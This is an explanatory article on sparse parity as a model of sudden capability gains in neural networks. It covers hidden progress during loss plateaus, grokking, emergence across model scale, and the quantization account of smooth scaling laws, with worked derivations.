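# Sparse parity as a model of sudden capability gains in neural networks

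## What sparse parity is and what sudden emergence means

Sparse parity is a problem in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a rule from examples. A learner receives strings of n random bits, each with a label. The label depends on only k of the n positions, where k is much smaller than n. It is 0 if an even number of those k positions contain a 1, and 1 if an odd number do. The learner must work out from the examples which positions matter.

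Theorists have used parity since the 1990s as a standard example of a rule that takes little data but a lot of computation to learn. It has attracted new attention because a neural network trained on it usually shows no improvement for a long time and then suddenly solves it. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have also seemed to acquire some skills suddenly as developers made them bigger. Researchers disagree about whether parity is a good model of what happens in language models.

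### The task, worked by hand

Suppose the strings have eight bits and the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 7. In the string 10110110, these positions contain 0, 1 and 1. The number of ones is even, so the label is 0. Flipping the bit at position 3 leaves a single one and changes the label to 1, while flipping the bit at position 5 does not change the label. Flipping any one hidden bit reverses the label whatever the other two are, so a hidden bit reveals nothing about the label on its own. In a random string with a 1 at position 3, for example, the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely.

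In a larger case, a learner that finds two of the three hidden positions still does no better than chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) plots training curves for n = 50 and k = 3, where there are 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible triples. If the hidden positions are again 2, 3 and 7, a learner that predicts with positions 2, 3 and 5 is right whenever bits 5 and 7 agree. In random strings they agree half the time, so the learner scores 50%. Of the 19,599 wrong triples, the 141 that contain two hidden positions have the same accuracy as the 16,215 that contain none.

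The formal version of this fact is the orthogonality of parities. Write each bit as a sign, −1 for a one and +1 for a zero. The parity over a set S of positions then becomes a product, χ_S(x), of the signs at those positions, and it equals −1 when the number of ones is odd. For two sets S and R and uniformly random strings x:

average of χ_S(x) · χ_R(x) = 1 if S = R, and 0 otherwise.

This is true because a position in both sets enters the product twice, and a sign times itself is 1, so it drops out. The remaining product has one independent random sign for each position in only one of the sets, so it averages to zero. In the example above, it is the sign at position 5 times the sign at position 7. Accuracy equals one half plus half the correlation, so zero correlation means 50% accuracy.

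A partial signal is any measurable improvement in score that a learner gets for a partly correct solution. Because of orthogonality, a learner that guesses sets of positions gets no signal until the whole set is right. This depends on the strings being uniformly random. If some bits were 1 more often than 0, or if the relevant bits tended to agree with one another, a partly correct guess could improve the score. Barak and colleagues list several earlier works in which networks learned parities efficiently because the inputs had such structure.

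Finding the hidden set takes few examples but can take a lot of computation. Each labelled string rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after 20 strings the expected number of wrong triples that still fit is about 0.02. A computer can check 19,600 triples in an instant, but with k = 10 there are already about ten billion candidate sets, and the number grows roughly as n^k. When every label is correct, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations quickly to find the hidden set. With even a small share of wrong labels, Gaussian elimination fails, and theorists believe that no fast method exists.

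Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, does not take the shortcut either. The reason has to do with the statistical query framework, which Kearns introduced in 1998 for the analysis of learning methods that tolerate noise. A learner in this framework never inspects an individual example. It submits some function of the string and the label and gets back the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ. Because parities are orthogonal, each query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of the candidate parities. A learner that finds the hidden set with T queries must therefore satisfy

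T / τ² ≥ c · n^k

for some constant c. What this lower bound adds to orthogonality is reach: it applies to every learner that works from noisy averages, whether or not it ever guesses a set of positions, and gradient descent is essentially such a learner. A gradient is itself an average over examples, and noisy variants of gradient descent fit into the framework, as *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) also notes.

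The bound concerns the search for an unknown member of a large family, so according to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) it cannot explain why networks struggle with one particular parity. The clearest case is the parity of all n bits. Only one such function exists, so there is nothing to search for, yet in practice it is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits. The bound also allows unusual exceptions. Gradient descent can be made to imitate Gaussian elimination if the gradients are accurate enough and the network is designed for the purpose, but ordinary networks do not do this.

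### Training a network on it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, including how confident it was, while accuracy is simply the share of examples it gets right. Gradient descent works out, for a batch of examples, which small change in each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. With θ for the weights, one step is

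θ ← (1 − λ) θ − η · (gradient of the average loss on the batch),

where η is the step size and λ, the weight decay, pulls the weights a little towards zero. In their main experiments Barak and colleagues drew a fresh random batch for every step. A network cannot get ahead by memorizing under these conditions, and its loss on the training data is in effect also its loss on new data.

They found that many kinds of network solve sparse parity this way. For strings of up to 30 bits and up to four hidden positions, every standard configuration reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials, given a suitable step size. The networks can do this because the gradient, unlike the accuracy of a guessed triple, contains a faint trace of the hidden positions from the start. Almost all of the training curves show a long plateau, in which the loss hardly changes and the accuracy stays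 close to chance, followed by a rapid fall in the error.

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an output at each position. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions. For each output, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights form the attention pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic task in which a transformer reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. To get an output bit right, the model has to attend to the three input bits that determine it and ignore the other thirteen.

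A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed can have different outcomes. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in five sizes with ten seeds each and 154 checkpoints per run. Checkpoints let researchers study when a skill appeared during training, as well as whether the finished model has it.

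### Three different events

People use "emergence" or "phase transition" to describe at least three phenomena in neural networks, and an explanation of one may not apply to the others.

Abrupt learning is a plateau in the training loss followed by a fast drop, within a single training run. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that reads 16 numbers and has to output the first number followed by the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. Each training step used 256 new examples. The loss stayed high for many steps and then quickly fell to its optimum, and accuracy rose just as fast. Performance can be above chance during a plateau. In this one, the transformer had already learned to copy the first number, the one easy part of the task, but was still failing on the sums.

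Emergence across scale is a comparison between finished models of different sizes. Most of the literature still starts from the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper's graphs plot performance against the amount of computation used in training, and each point is a separate model. Performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

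That gap between two families of models is a reason not to treat the threshold as a property of the skill. Wei and colleagues note that it can shift with the quality of the training data and other choices. They also give an example of how hard such thresholds were to foresee. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's later PaLM model, which had broadly the same design but 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

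Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, name two defining properties of emergence across scale, sharpness and unpredictability. These are separate properties, since a change can be sharp but still predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this definition, along with the objection that the choice of metric creates the jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) records a second usage, in which an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Sparse parity has no bearing on that sense, because the network trains on the same task it is later tested on.

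Grokking is late generalization, after the network already fits its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half barely improved until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. The training loss fell early, whereas in abrupt learning it stays flat. Grokking also requires a fixed set of examples for the network to memorize, so it cannot occur when every batch is new. Barak and colleagues also produced it with sparse parity by reusing a limited number of examples and applying weight decay.

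Abrupt learning can produce emergence across scale, but either can occur without the other. Suppose each model learns a skill in one jump, and larger models jump sooner. If training stops at a fixed step after the large models have jumped but before the small ones have, only the large models will have the skill. If all the models jump before training ends, every run contains a jump but the finished models show no difference. A skill that improves gradually in every run could still look emergent across scale if its final level is useless at one size and good at the next size trained. Graphs of performance against size also usually show only one run per size, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. When they trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds, many sizes produced one group of clear successes and another of clear failures.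 A jump between two points on such a graph may therefore reflect the seed as much as the size of the model.

### The question in dispute

Sparse parity is a proven case of abrupt learning. Researchers hold four main views on whether the sudden skills of language models have the same cause, and whether we can therefore learn anything from parity about when the next one will appear.

Barak and colleagues developed the hidden-progress view from parity itself. On this view, the network moves steadily towards the solution throughout the plateau, but this progress does not show in the loss or the accuracy. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models acquire many indivisible skills, each in a small jump, and that the smooth overall loss is the average of these jumps. The partial-signal view is that natural tasks, unlike parity, reward partly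 correct solutions. In this respect they resemble the functions that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) studied in *SGD learning on neural networks*, whose simple terms lead a network to the complex ones a few variables at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues hold that the suddenness comes mostly from the measurement, because a score that counts only fully correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden.

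## The view that sudden skills rest on slow, hidden progress

Barak and colleagues argue that training on sparse parity strengthens the weights on the hidden positions from the first steps onwards, but that loss and accuracy improve only when this process is almost over. They reject the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the hidden positions. Random search had seemed plausible because, on small problems, ordinary networks learned sparse parity in roughly as many steps as a blind search through the candidate sets would take. The plateaus in their training curves also looked like those of a blind search.

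### How widely the result holds

The experiments covered 15 configurations, which differed in architecture, size and activation function (the function a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs). Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Three of these used ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, and the other three raised the sum to the k-th power. Most of the others used wave-like or zigzag activation functions, which allow even a single neuron to compute a parity.

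Every configuration succeeded in at least 5 of 25 trials at a suitable step size, for strings of 10 to 30 bits and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. *Understanding Training Dynamics in Deep Learning Using Simplified Models* (Goel, 2024), a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, adds deeper networks and transformers to the list of successful learners and gives a range of widths from k neurons to a million. Nothing in these networks favoured rules that depend on only a few bits.

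The 20% threshold is low. A configuration that failed in 20 of 25 trials at its best step size would still have passed, so the experiments show that ordinary training can find the hidden positions but provide less evidence about how reliably it does so. They also don't establish how the networks found them. With 30 bits and four hidden positions, there are 27,405 candidate sets. A learner that tried one random set per step would have about a 97% chance of finding the right one within the 100,000 steps that Barak and colleagues allowed.

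For short strings, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the length n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the best scaling that the statistical query bound permits. For longer strings, the scaling was worse. The experiments therefore support the claim in the paper's subtitle, that networks learn parities "near the computational limit", only for small instances.

### The evidence against random search

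Goel calls the rival explanation "stumbling in the dark". On this hypothesis, noise in the training batches pushes the weights around, and every few steps they have a chance of about n^(−k) of landing on the hidden set. The hypothesis is serious because physicists' models of a particle under random kicks behave similarly. Random search and hidden progress both predict a running time of about n^k, so running time cannot be used to distinguish them.

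The spread of running times can help distinguish hidden progress from random search. A random search has no memory, so its chance of success is the same at every step. In a million runs, about 10,000 should therefore finish within the first hundredth of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of one setting and found no successes near the start. Every run seemed to need a minimum amount of training first.

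They also looked at what makes one run faster than another. The finishing time depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network happened to receive. A network with good initial weights finished early on different streams of data. In a random search driven by batch noise, the finishing time should depend on the examples.

Neither observation rules out luck entirely, because the initial weights are random. Goel describes an intermediate case from later work, in which each neuron starts with connections to only a few of the inputs. A wide network is then more likely to start, by chance, with some neurons connected to several of the hidden positions, and training gradually strengthens those neurons.

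### What the first gradient contains

Networks that do not search at random need a signal to guide them. Barak and colleagues found one by calculating the first gradient, although orthogonality seems to rule out such a signal.

Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights on the n bits all equal 1. Write the bits and the label as signs, as before, and let the loss on each example be −y · f(x), where y is the label and f(x) is the neuron's output. This loss falls when the output agrees with the label. A small increase in the weight on bit i changes the output only if the neuron is on, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. The gradient for that weight is therefore

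−average of [ y · x_i · (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off) ].

The label y is the product of the signs at the k hidden positions. If i is one of those positions, multiplying y by x_i removes that bit from the product, because a sign times itself is 1, and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying by x_i adds a bit, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient for the weight on bit i thus measures how well the neuron's on-off state correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, or k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant.

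With equal weights, the neuron is on whenever more than half of the signs are +1. It takes a majority vote. The majority vote has a small correlation with every parity of an odd number of bits, and the correlation shrinks as the parity gets longer. For a parity of j bits it is of order n^(−j/2). When k is even, this gives

relevant bits: order n^(−(k−1)/2)  
irrelevant bits: order n^(−(k+1)/2).

The difference between the two quantities is called the Fourier gap, after the Fourier coefficients of a function, which are its correlations with the parities. The second quantity is much smaller than the first, so the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2).

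With 51 bits and four hidden positions, the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.0023 for each relevant bit and 0.00015 for each irrelevant one, and the gradient is half the correlation in each case. One step of gradient descent therefore moves each of the four relevant weights about 16 times as far as each of the other 47. Any two different parities are still orthogonal, but a majority vote is a mixture of a huge number of parities in tiny amounts. Only those that differ from the hidden parity by one bit appear in the gradient.

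These figures are averages over all possible strings, but a network trains on only a sample. Random variation in the sample hides a correlation of size γ until the network has processed about 1/γ² examples. With 51 bits and four hidden positions, that is about 220,000 examples, or nearly 7,000 batches of 32. Goel uses this to explain both findings about running times. No run finishes very early because none can succeed with far fewer examples, and the initial weights affect the running time because the size of the gap depends on them.

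The same calculation shows why this route is about as fast as the statistical query bound allows. One neuron's gradient contains n averages, one for each weight, and each must be accurate to about n^(−(k−1)/2). With T = n and τ² = n^(−(k−1)), the ratio T/τ² is n^k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later proved that a two-layer network can match n^k up to logarithmic factors. Its training method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with batches of about n^(k−1) examples and a number of steps proportional to k · log n. The poorer scaling that Barak and colleagues saw for larger n is therefore not an inherent limit of gradient methods.

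After the first step, the weights on the hidden bits can reinforce each other's growth, while the irrelevant weights get no such reinforcement. With two hidden positions, the gradient for the weight on the first hidden bit is proportional to the correlation between the neuron's state and the second hidden bit. A larger weight on the second bit raises this correlation, so the first weight grows faster, and the larger first weight in turn speeds up the growth of the second.

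Barak and colleagues proved the first half of this account. With a batch large enough to make the gap visible, a single gradient is enough to identify the relevant bits, and the rest of training is then easy. A two-layer ReLU network of width 2^O(k) can learn the task this way in about n^k total computing time. In the experiments, however, batches had at most 1,024 examples. For all but the smallest problems, a single batch of that size is too noisy to reveal the gap, so the signal has to build up over many steps while the weights are changing.

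Goel says that a step-by-step analysis of that process is hard and the size of the gap is unknown for neurons with general random weights. The calculation above works for weights of +1 and −1. It also needs an even k, because a majority vote has no correlation with a parity of an even number of bits. For an odd k, the neuron also needs an offset. The gradual amplification of the gap has been proved for some networks, but Goel calls it a hypothesis for ordinary training.

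*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on this idea, starting from the same gap but replacing each full majority vote with a neuron that reads a pool of only s bits. The signal is then of order s^(−(k−1)/2), so a smaller pool gives a stronger signal but requires more neurons to ensure that the right bits appear together in some pool.

### Why the error stays flat for so long

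The Fourier gap explains how training can find the hidden positions, but not the shape of the curve, since one might expect steady growth in the right weights to reduce the error steadily. To follow the whole course of training, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that they call a disjoint-PolyNet.

The network divides the input into k blocks of equal size, and exactly one hidden position lies in each block. It takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the k sums together. Multiplying out this product gives a long list of terms, each containing one bit from every block. Only the term with all k hidden bits correlates with the label. With the same loss as before, the average loss is therefore minus the product of the k relevant weights. Gradient descent with very small steps increases each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1,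 while the irrelevant weights on average stay where they are. If all the relevant weights start out equal, they remain equal, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 4 and a starting value of 1, the solution is

w(t) = 1 / √(1 − 2t).

The weight grows slowly at first and then shoots up, going to infinity at t = 0.5. (With a loss that stops rewarding larger outputs once the answers are right, the growth would level off.)

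Suppose that each block has 100 bits and that its 99 irrelevant weights stay at 1 or −1. Together, the irrelevant bits add a random number of typical size √99, or about 10, to the block's sum. The relevant bit is hard to detect in the sum until its weight is of similar size. That weight reaches 10 when 1 − 2t = 0.01, or t = 0.495, which is 99% of the way to the point where it diverges.

Let c be the correlation between the sign of one block's sum and the relevant bit in that block. The network's output is the product of four such signs, so its correlation with the label is c⁴ and its error is (1 − c⁴)/2. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives the following course of training.

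| Relevant weight | Share of the time elapsed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 96% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 8% |

The plateau occurs because the growth of the weights accelerates and because the error depends on the fourth power of each block's correlation with its hidden bit, so small improvements barely change it. When the relevant weight has doubled to 2, three quarters of the training time has passed, but each block's sign matches its hidden bit only about 58% of the time, a correlation of 0.16. Raised to the fourth power, this becomes 0.0006. An evaluator would need more than two million test examples to distinguish the network from random guessing.

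The plateau takes up a larger share of the time as k grows. With m bits in each block, a fraction m^(1−k/2) of the time remains once the relevant weight is comparable to the noise. For m = 100, this is 10% when k = 3, 1% when k = 4 and 0.01% when k = 6. Barak and colleagues prove a result of this form for every k of at least 3. When k = 2, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth, which never diverges, so there is no final moment to measure the plateau against.

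Whether progress in this process looks steady depends on which quantity is plotted. The weight spends three quarters of the time going from 1 to 2, so a graph of it would also look flat and then steep, though less so than a graph of the error. The quantity 1/w² falls in a straight line throughout. Plotting it requires knowing which weights are relevant, which in this network means knowing the answer. For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues used a measure that does not require the answer, based on how far the weights have moved from their initial values, and found that it rose during the plateau.

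The disjoint-PolyNet is much simpler than the networks in the experiments. Its blocks are fixed in advance, with one hidden position in each, and the derivation ignores the noise from finite batches. It still shows that a plateau requires neither a random search nor an obstacle that training suddenly overcomes. The same equation governs the weights before, during and after the drop.

In two of the 15 configurations, the error began to fall at once, with no plateau. Both were two-layer networks, one with 100 neurons and one with 1,000, that raise each neuron's weighted sum to the k-th power. This activation function probably explains the missing plateau. Multiplying out the k-th power gives, among many other terms, the product of the k hidden bits, so every neuron's output contains a small amount of the correct answer before training begins. A wide layer has many such outputs, and the network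 can start to combine them immediately. These exceptions show that the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

### From parity to large models

Barak and colleagues present their work as a contribution to explaining emergence. They begin with reports that deep learning systems gain new capabilities as developers scale up datasets, model sizes and training times. The parity experiments bear directly on dataset size and training time. Because every training step uses fresh examples, a long plateau in training time is also a long plateau in the amount of data, and a network that stops 90% of the way through it will appear to have learned nothing. The derivation above does not compare small networks with large ones, so this argument does not extend to model size.

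Proponents of this view conclude that a flat loss or accuracy curve is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. A skill that appears suddenly may have been building up for a long time, and other measurements might reveal that progress. Sparse parity shows that a model can progress continuously while its curve stays flat, but it doesn't establish how often this happens on other tasks.

Boaz Barak discussed the comparison with language models in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He imagines an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Barak compares the parity result to the work of Schaeffer and colleagues because in both cases a gradually changing quantity underlies an abrupt change.

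Anyone can measure the height of a failed jump, but progress on parity can be measured only by looking inside the network. The answer to a parity problem is a single bit, so a wrong answer cannot be nearly right, and even the loss, which takes the network's confidence into account, barely moves during the plateau. A more forgiving score for the outputs would therefore not make the sudden gain disappear.

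Barak also does not conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can ruin the result. The chance of complete success then rises much more sharply than the chance of success at any one step. If researchers knew the steps, they could track each one and predict the outcome, but often they do not know how to break a task down before some model has solved it. A developer might therefore predict a model's overall loss precisely but not which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation cannot. On this view, gradual progress exists, but researchers may not find it in time to make a forecast.

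Whether any of this carries over to natural tasks depends on whether they contain subtasks that resemble parity, which Barak and colleagues leave open. Two of the co-authors have since defended the general approach. Edelman (2024), in *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, treats sparse parity as one of several model systems, simple tasks that researchers study to understand larger networks, and writes that such systems can help explain how capabilities emerge during training. Goel describes parity as a proxy for feature learning, the process by which a network discovers which aspects of its input matter, and notes that parity computations are building blocks of several reasoning problems.

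That last point gives some reason to expect parity-like subtasks in natural data. For example, working out whether a light is on after several flips of its switch means computing a parity. But a task can contain a parity and still be easy to learn. The hidden-progress account depends on training data in which the combination of features matters and the individual features carry almost no information about the answer. Text about light switches will include many cases with only one or two flips, and a model can learn from those first. The experiments with random bit strings exclude such easier cases by design, so they cannot show how common the harder subtasks are in language models' training data.

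## The view that smooth loss curves are sums of many small jumps

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or training steps, which seems to count against sudden learning. The loss roughly follows a power law, which means that each doubling of the resource removes the same fraction of the loss that further learning could still remove. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to reconcile this smooth curve with sudden learning. In their model, the curve is the average of many small jumps.

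### From skills to scaling laws

The model makes three assumptions. Prediction requires a large number of indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, the quanta, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. Finally, the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, so that the k-th most common one matters for a share

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

of all predictions, where α is a positive number.

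In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network with the first n quanta still pays the extra loss b − a on every prediction that needs a later one:

L_n − a = (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(−α).

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, since integrating k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity gives n^(−α)/α.

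The scaling law also depends on how many quanta a network can learn with given resources. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C of them, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D · p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so if the n-th quantum is the last one learned, D · p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

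The loss falls with training steps at the same exponent as with data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first quantum takes T steps to learn, the k-th takes T · k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the 10th takes about 25T steps and the 100th about 631T. The loss should then fall with an exponent of 0.4 in parameters, and of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, in data and steps.

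### A dataset of 500 parities

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on multitask sparse parity, a dataset that combines many parity tasks. Each input starts with one control bit per task, only one of which is on, followed by n random bits. The active control bit determines which k of the random bits decide the label. The main experiment used 500 tasks, with n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 examples. In separate runs, the researchers reused fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

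The table shows what the model predicts for these settings, if every unlearned task has the same loss.

| Task, by frequency | Share of examples | Time to learn it | Average loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | T | 65% |
| 10th | 1.4% | 25T | 26% |
| 100th | 0.05% | 631T | 6.5% |

Each jump lowers the average loss only in proportion to the task's share of the examples. The first jump removes about a third of the loss, but the hundredth removes one part in 2,000 and would be invisible on a graph of the average.

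The networks behaved much as the model predicts. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly along a rough power law. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Networks learned each task only above an approximate size, so abilities appeared suddenly as networks got larger as well as during training.

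The exponents fitted less well. Learning time grew as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). At the measured rate, the network would learn the 10th skill at about 14T and the 100th at about 185T. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 in training steps instead of the predicted 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tasks being learned faster than expected, but putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the exponent only to 0.35. The limited number of tasks probably explains some of the rest, because the derivation assumes infinitely many, increasingly rare skills, whereas here the loss reaches zero after the 500th.

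The scaling exponent for network size also differed from the prediction. It was below α when α was small and above α when α was large. Size may affect how easily a network learns as well as how much it can hold. The exponent for data was too high when α was small, possibly because the researchers stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they also counted tasks learned later, the number of learned tasks grew with the data roughly as predicted.

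### Whether natural text fits the assumptions

Researchers choose the skills and their frequencies in multitask sparse parity, but they have to infer both for natural text. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the gradient of the loss on each token. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. Many groups were coherent. One contained cases where the model had to continue a numerical sequence, though the numbers differed.

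The sizes of these groups can be used to test the assumed power law. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 in the number of parameters, so group size should fall with rank with an exponent of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about −1.24, which they consider consistent with the prediction because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

This result supports the theory only weakly. A power of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, almost three times the exponent of the actual loss curve. On multitask sparse parity, the same method gave a power of about −1.1, when the correct value was −1.4. That error is nearly twice the gap between theory and measurement in language.

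*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training and that the groups they find often do not correspond to interpretable skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also found that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes.

Researchers still use the quantization model despite these doubts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) relies on it, without testing it, to argue that an architecture able to express more discrete tasks should reach a lower loss with the same parameters and data.

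### Calculating when each skill appears

Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills are learned in jumps and that rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both from gradient descent in a simplified network. They represented the k-th skill as a function g_k(x) that equals the correct parity, +1 or −1, when the control bits select task k, and 0 otherwise. No two of these functions are non-zero on the same input, so they are orthogonal and learning one does not affect another.

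The network's output is the sum of a_k · b_k · g_k(x) over all the skills, where a_k and b_k are adjustable weights. Their product R_k is the strength of the skill, and the correct answer requires R_k to equal a fixed number S. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k and vice versa, so growth in either weight speeds up the other. If the two start out equal and positive, gradient descent with very small steps gives

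dR/dt = 2 · η · p · R · (S − R),

where η is the step size and p is the skill's frequency. Growth is slow at first because R is small and slow at the end because S − R is small. The solution is the logistic curve

R(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · e^(−rt)), with r = 2 · η · p · S,

where R₀ is the initial strength. A skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

The simplified network has the parities built in and only needs to scale them up, while a real network must also learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by including a constant factor B in each g_k, which multiplies the growth rate by B². They chose B² = 1/22 to fit an ordinary two-layer network trained on one skill. With no further fitting, the formula predicted when a network of 1,000 neurons would acquire each of five skills. The test used three hidden positions among 32 bits and α =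 0.6, so the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long as the first.

The predicted and actual starting times agreed well, but the network took longer than predicted to reach full strength because it uses several neurons to compute each parity, and some of them lag behind. A transformer trained on five such tasks also acquired them at times proportional to k^(α+1). These results are closer to the assumed 1/p than to the p^(−0.81) that Michaud and colleagues measured. The training method may account for the difference. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the steps for each weight, whereas Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their two-layer network.

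Similar formulas, again calibrated on a single skill, predicted how skill strength depends on the amount of data and the size of the network. The network needed about 800 examples of a skill and about four neurons to learn it. These predictions were less accurate. Skill strength rose more abruptly with data than predicted, and results at a given width varied greatly between runs, because some networks used their neurons for a rare skill and missed a more common one.

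### How sudden the jumps are

The logistic curve makes it possible to calculate how long each jump lasts. Solving it for the time at which the skill reaches a fraction x of its final strength gives

t_x = [ln(S/R₀ − 1) + ln(x/(1 − x))] / r.

The second logarithm is zero at the midpoint, ln 9 at x = 0.9 and −ln 9 at x = 0.1. The rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the midpoint time, therefore lasts

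2 · ln 9 / ln(S/R₀ − 1) ≈ 4.39 / ln(S/R₀ − 1).

Frequency, step size and B cancel out of the ratio of the rise's duration to the midpoint time. This ratio is about 64% if the skill's initial strength is a thousandth of its final strength, and 32% if it is a millionth. For the ratio to be 10%, the initial strength would have to be around 10^(−19) of the final strength.

These jumps are much more gradual than those in Barak and colleagues' disjoint-PolyNet, where growth accelerates more sharply as k increases. The solvable model always multiplies weights in pairs, however long the parity is, and B only stretches the time axis. The model can therefore predict when a skill appears, but not how abruptly a network learns a hard parity.

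Part of the apparent suddenness comes from the logarithmic axes that scaling graphs usually have. With R₀ at a thousandth of S, the skill reaches 10% of its strength at 68% of the midpoint time and 90% at 132%, so the rise takes slightly less than a doubling of training time. On a logarithmic axis running from T to 631T, this rise takes up only a tenth of the width and looks like a step.

Wide jumps also overlap. For α = 0.4, when the 100th skill is at its midpoint, about fifty skills, from roughly the 82nd to the 131st, are between 10% and 90% of full strength. The average loss is smooth both because each skill contributes so little and because many skills are improving at once.

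A smooth power law is therefore not evidence for jumps. Nam and colleagues' derivation of the exponent α/(α+1) for training time requires the loss on each skill to depend only on the skill's frequency multiplied by the elapsed time. If rarer skills follow the same loss curve more slowly, the exponent is the same whatever the curve's shape, provided that the loss on each skill eventually falls fast enough. Skills that improve gradually from the first step could produce the same average curve as skills that arrive suddenly, so distinguishing the two cases requires measuring skills separately.

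### Networks that have to find the skills themselves

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network with no skills built in. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The target is a sum of many terms, each with its own strength and each depending on the input along a single direction. The network starts from random weights and has to find these directions. One neuron may initially point partly towards several of them, and all the neurons share the same error, so the skills may not develop separately.

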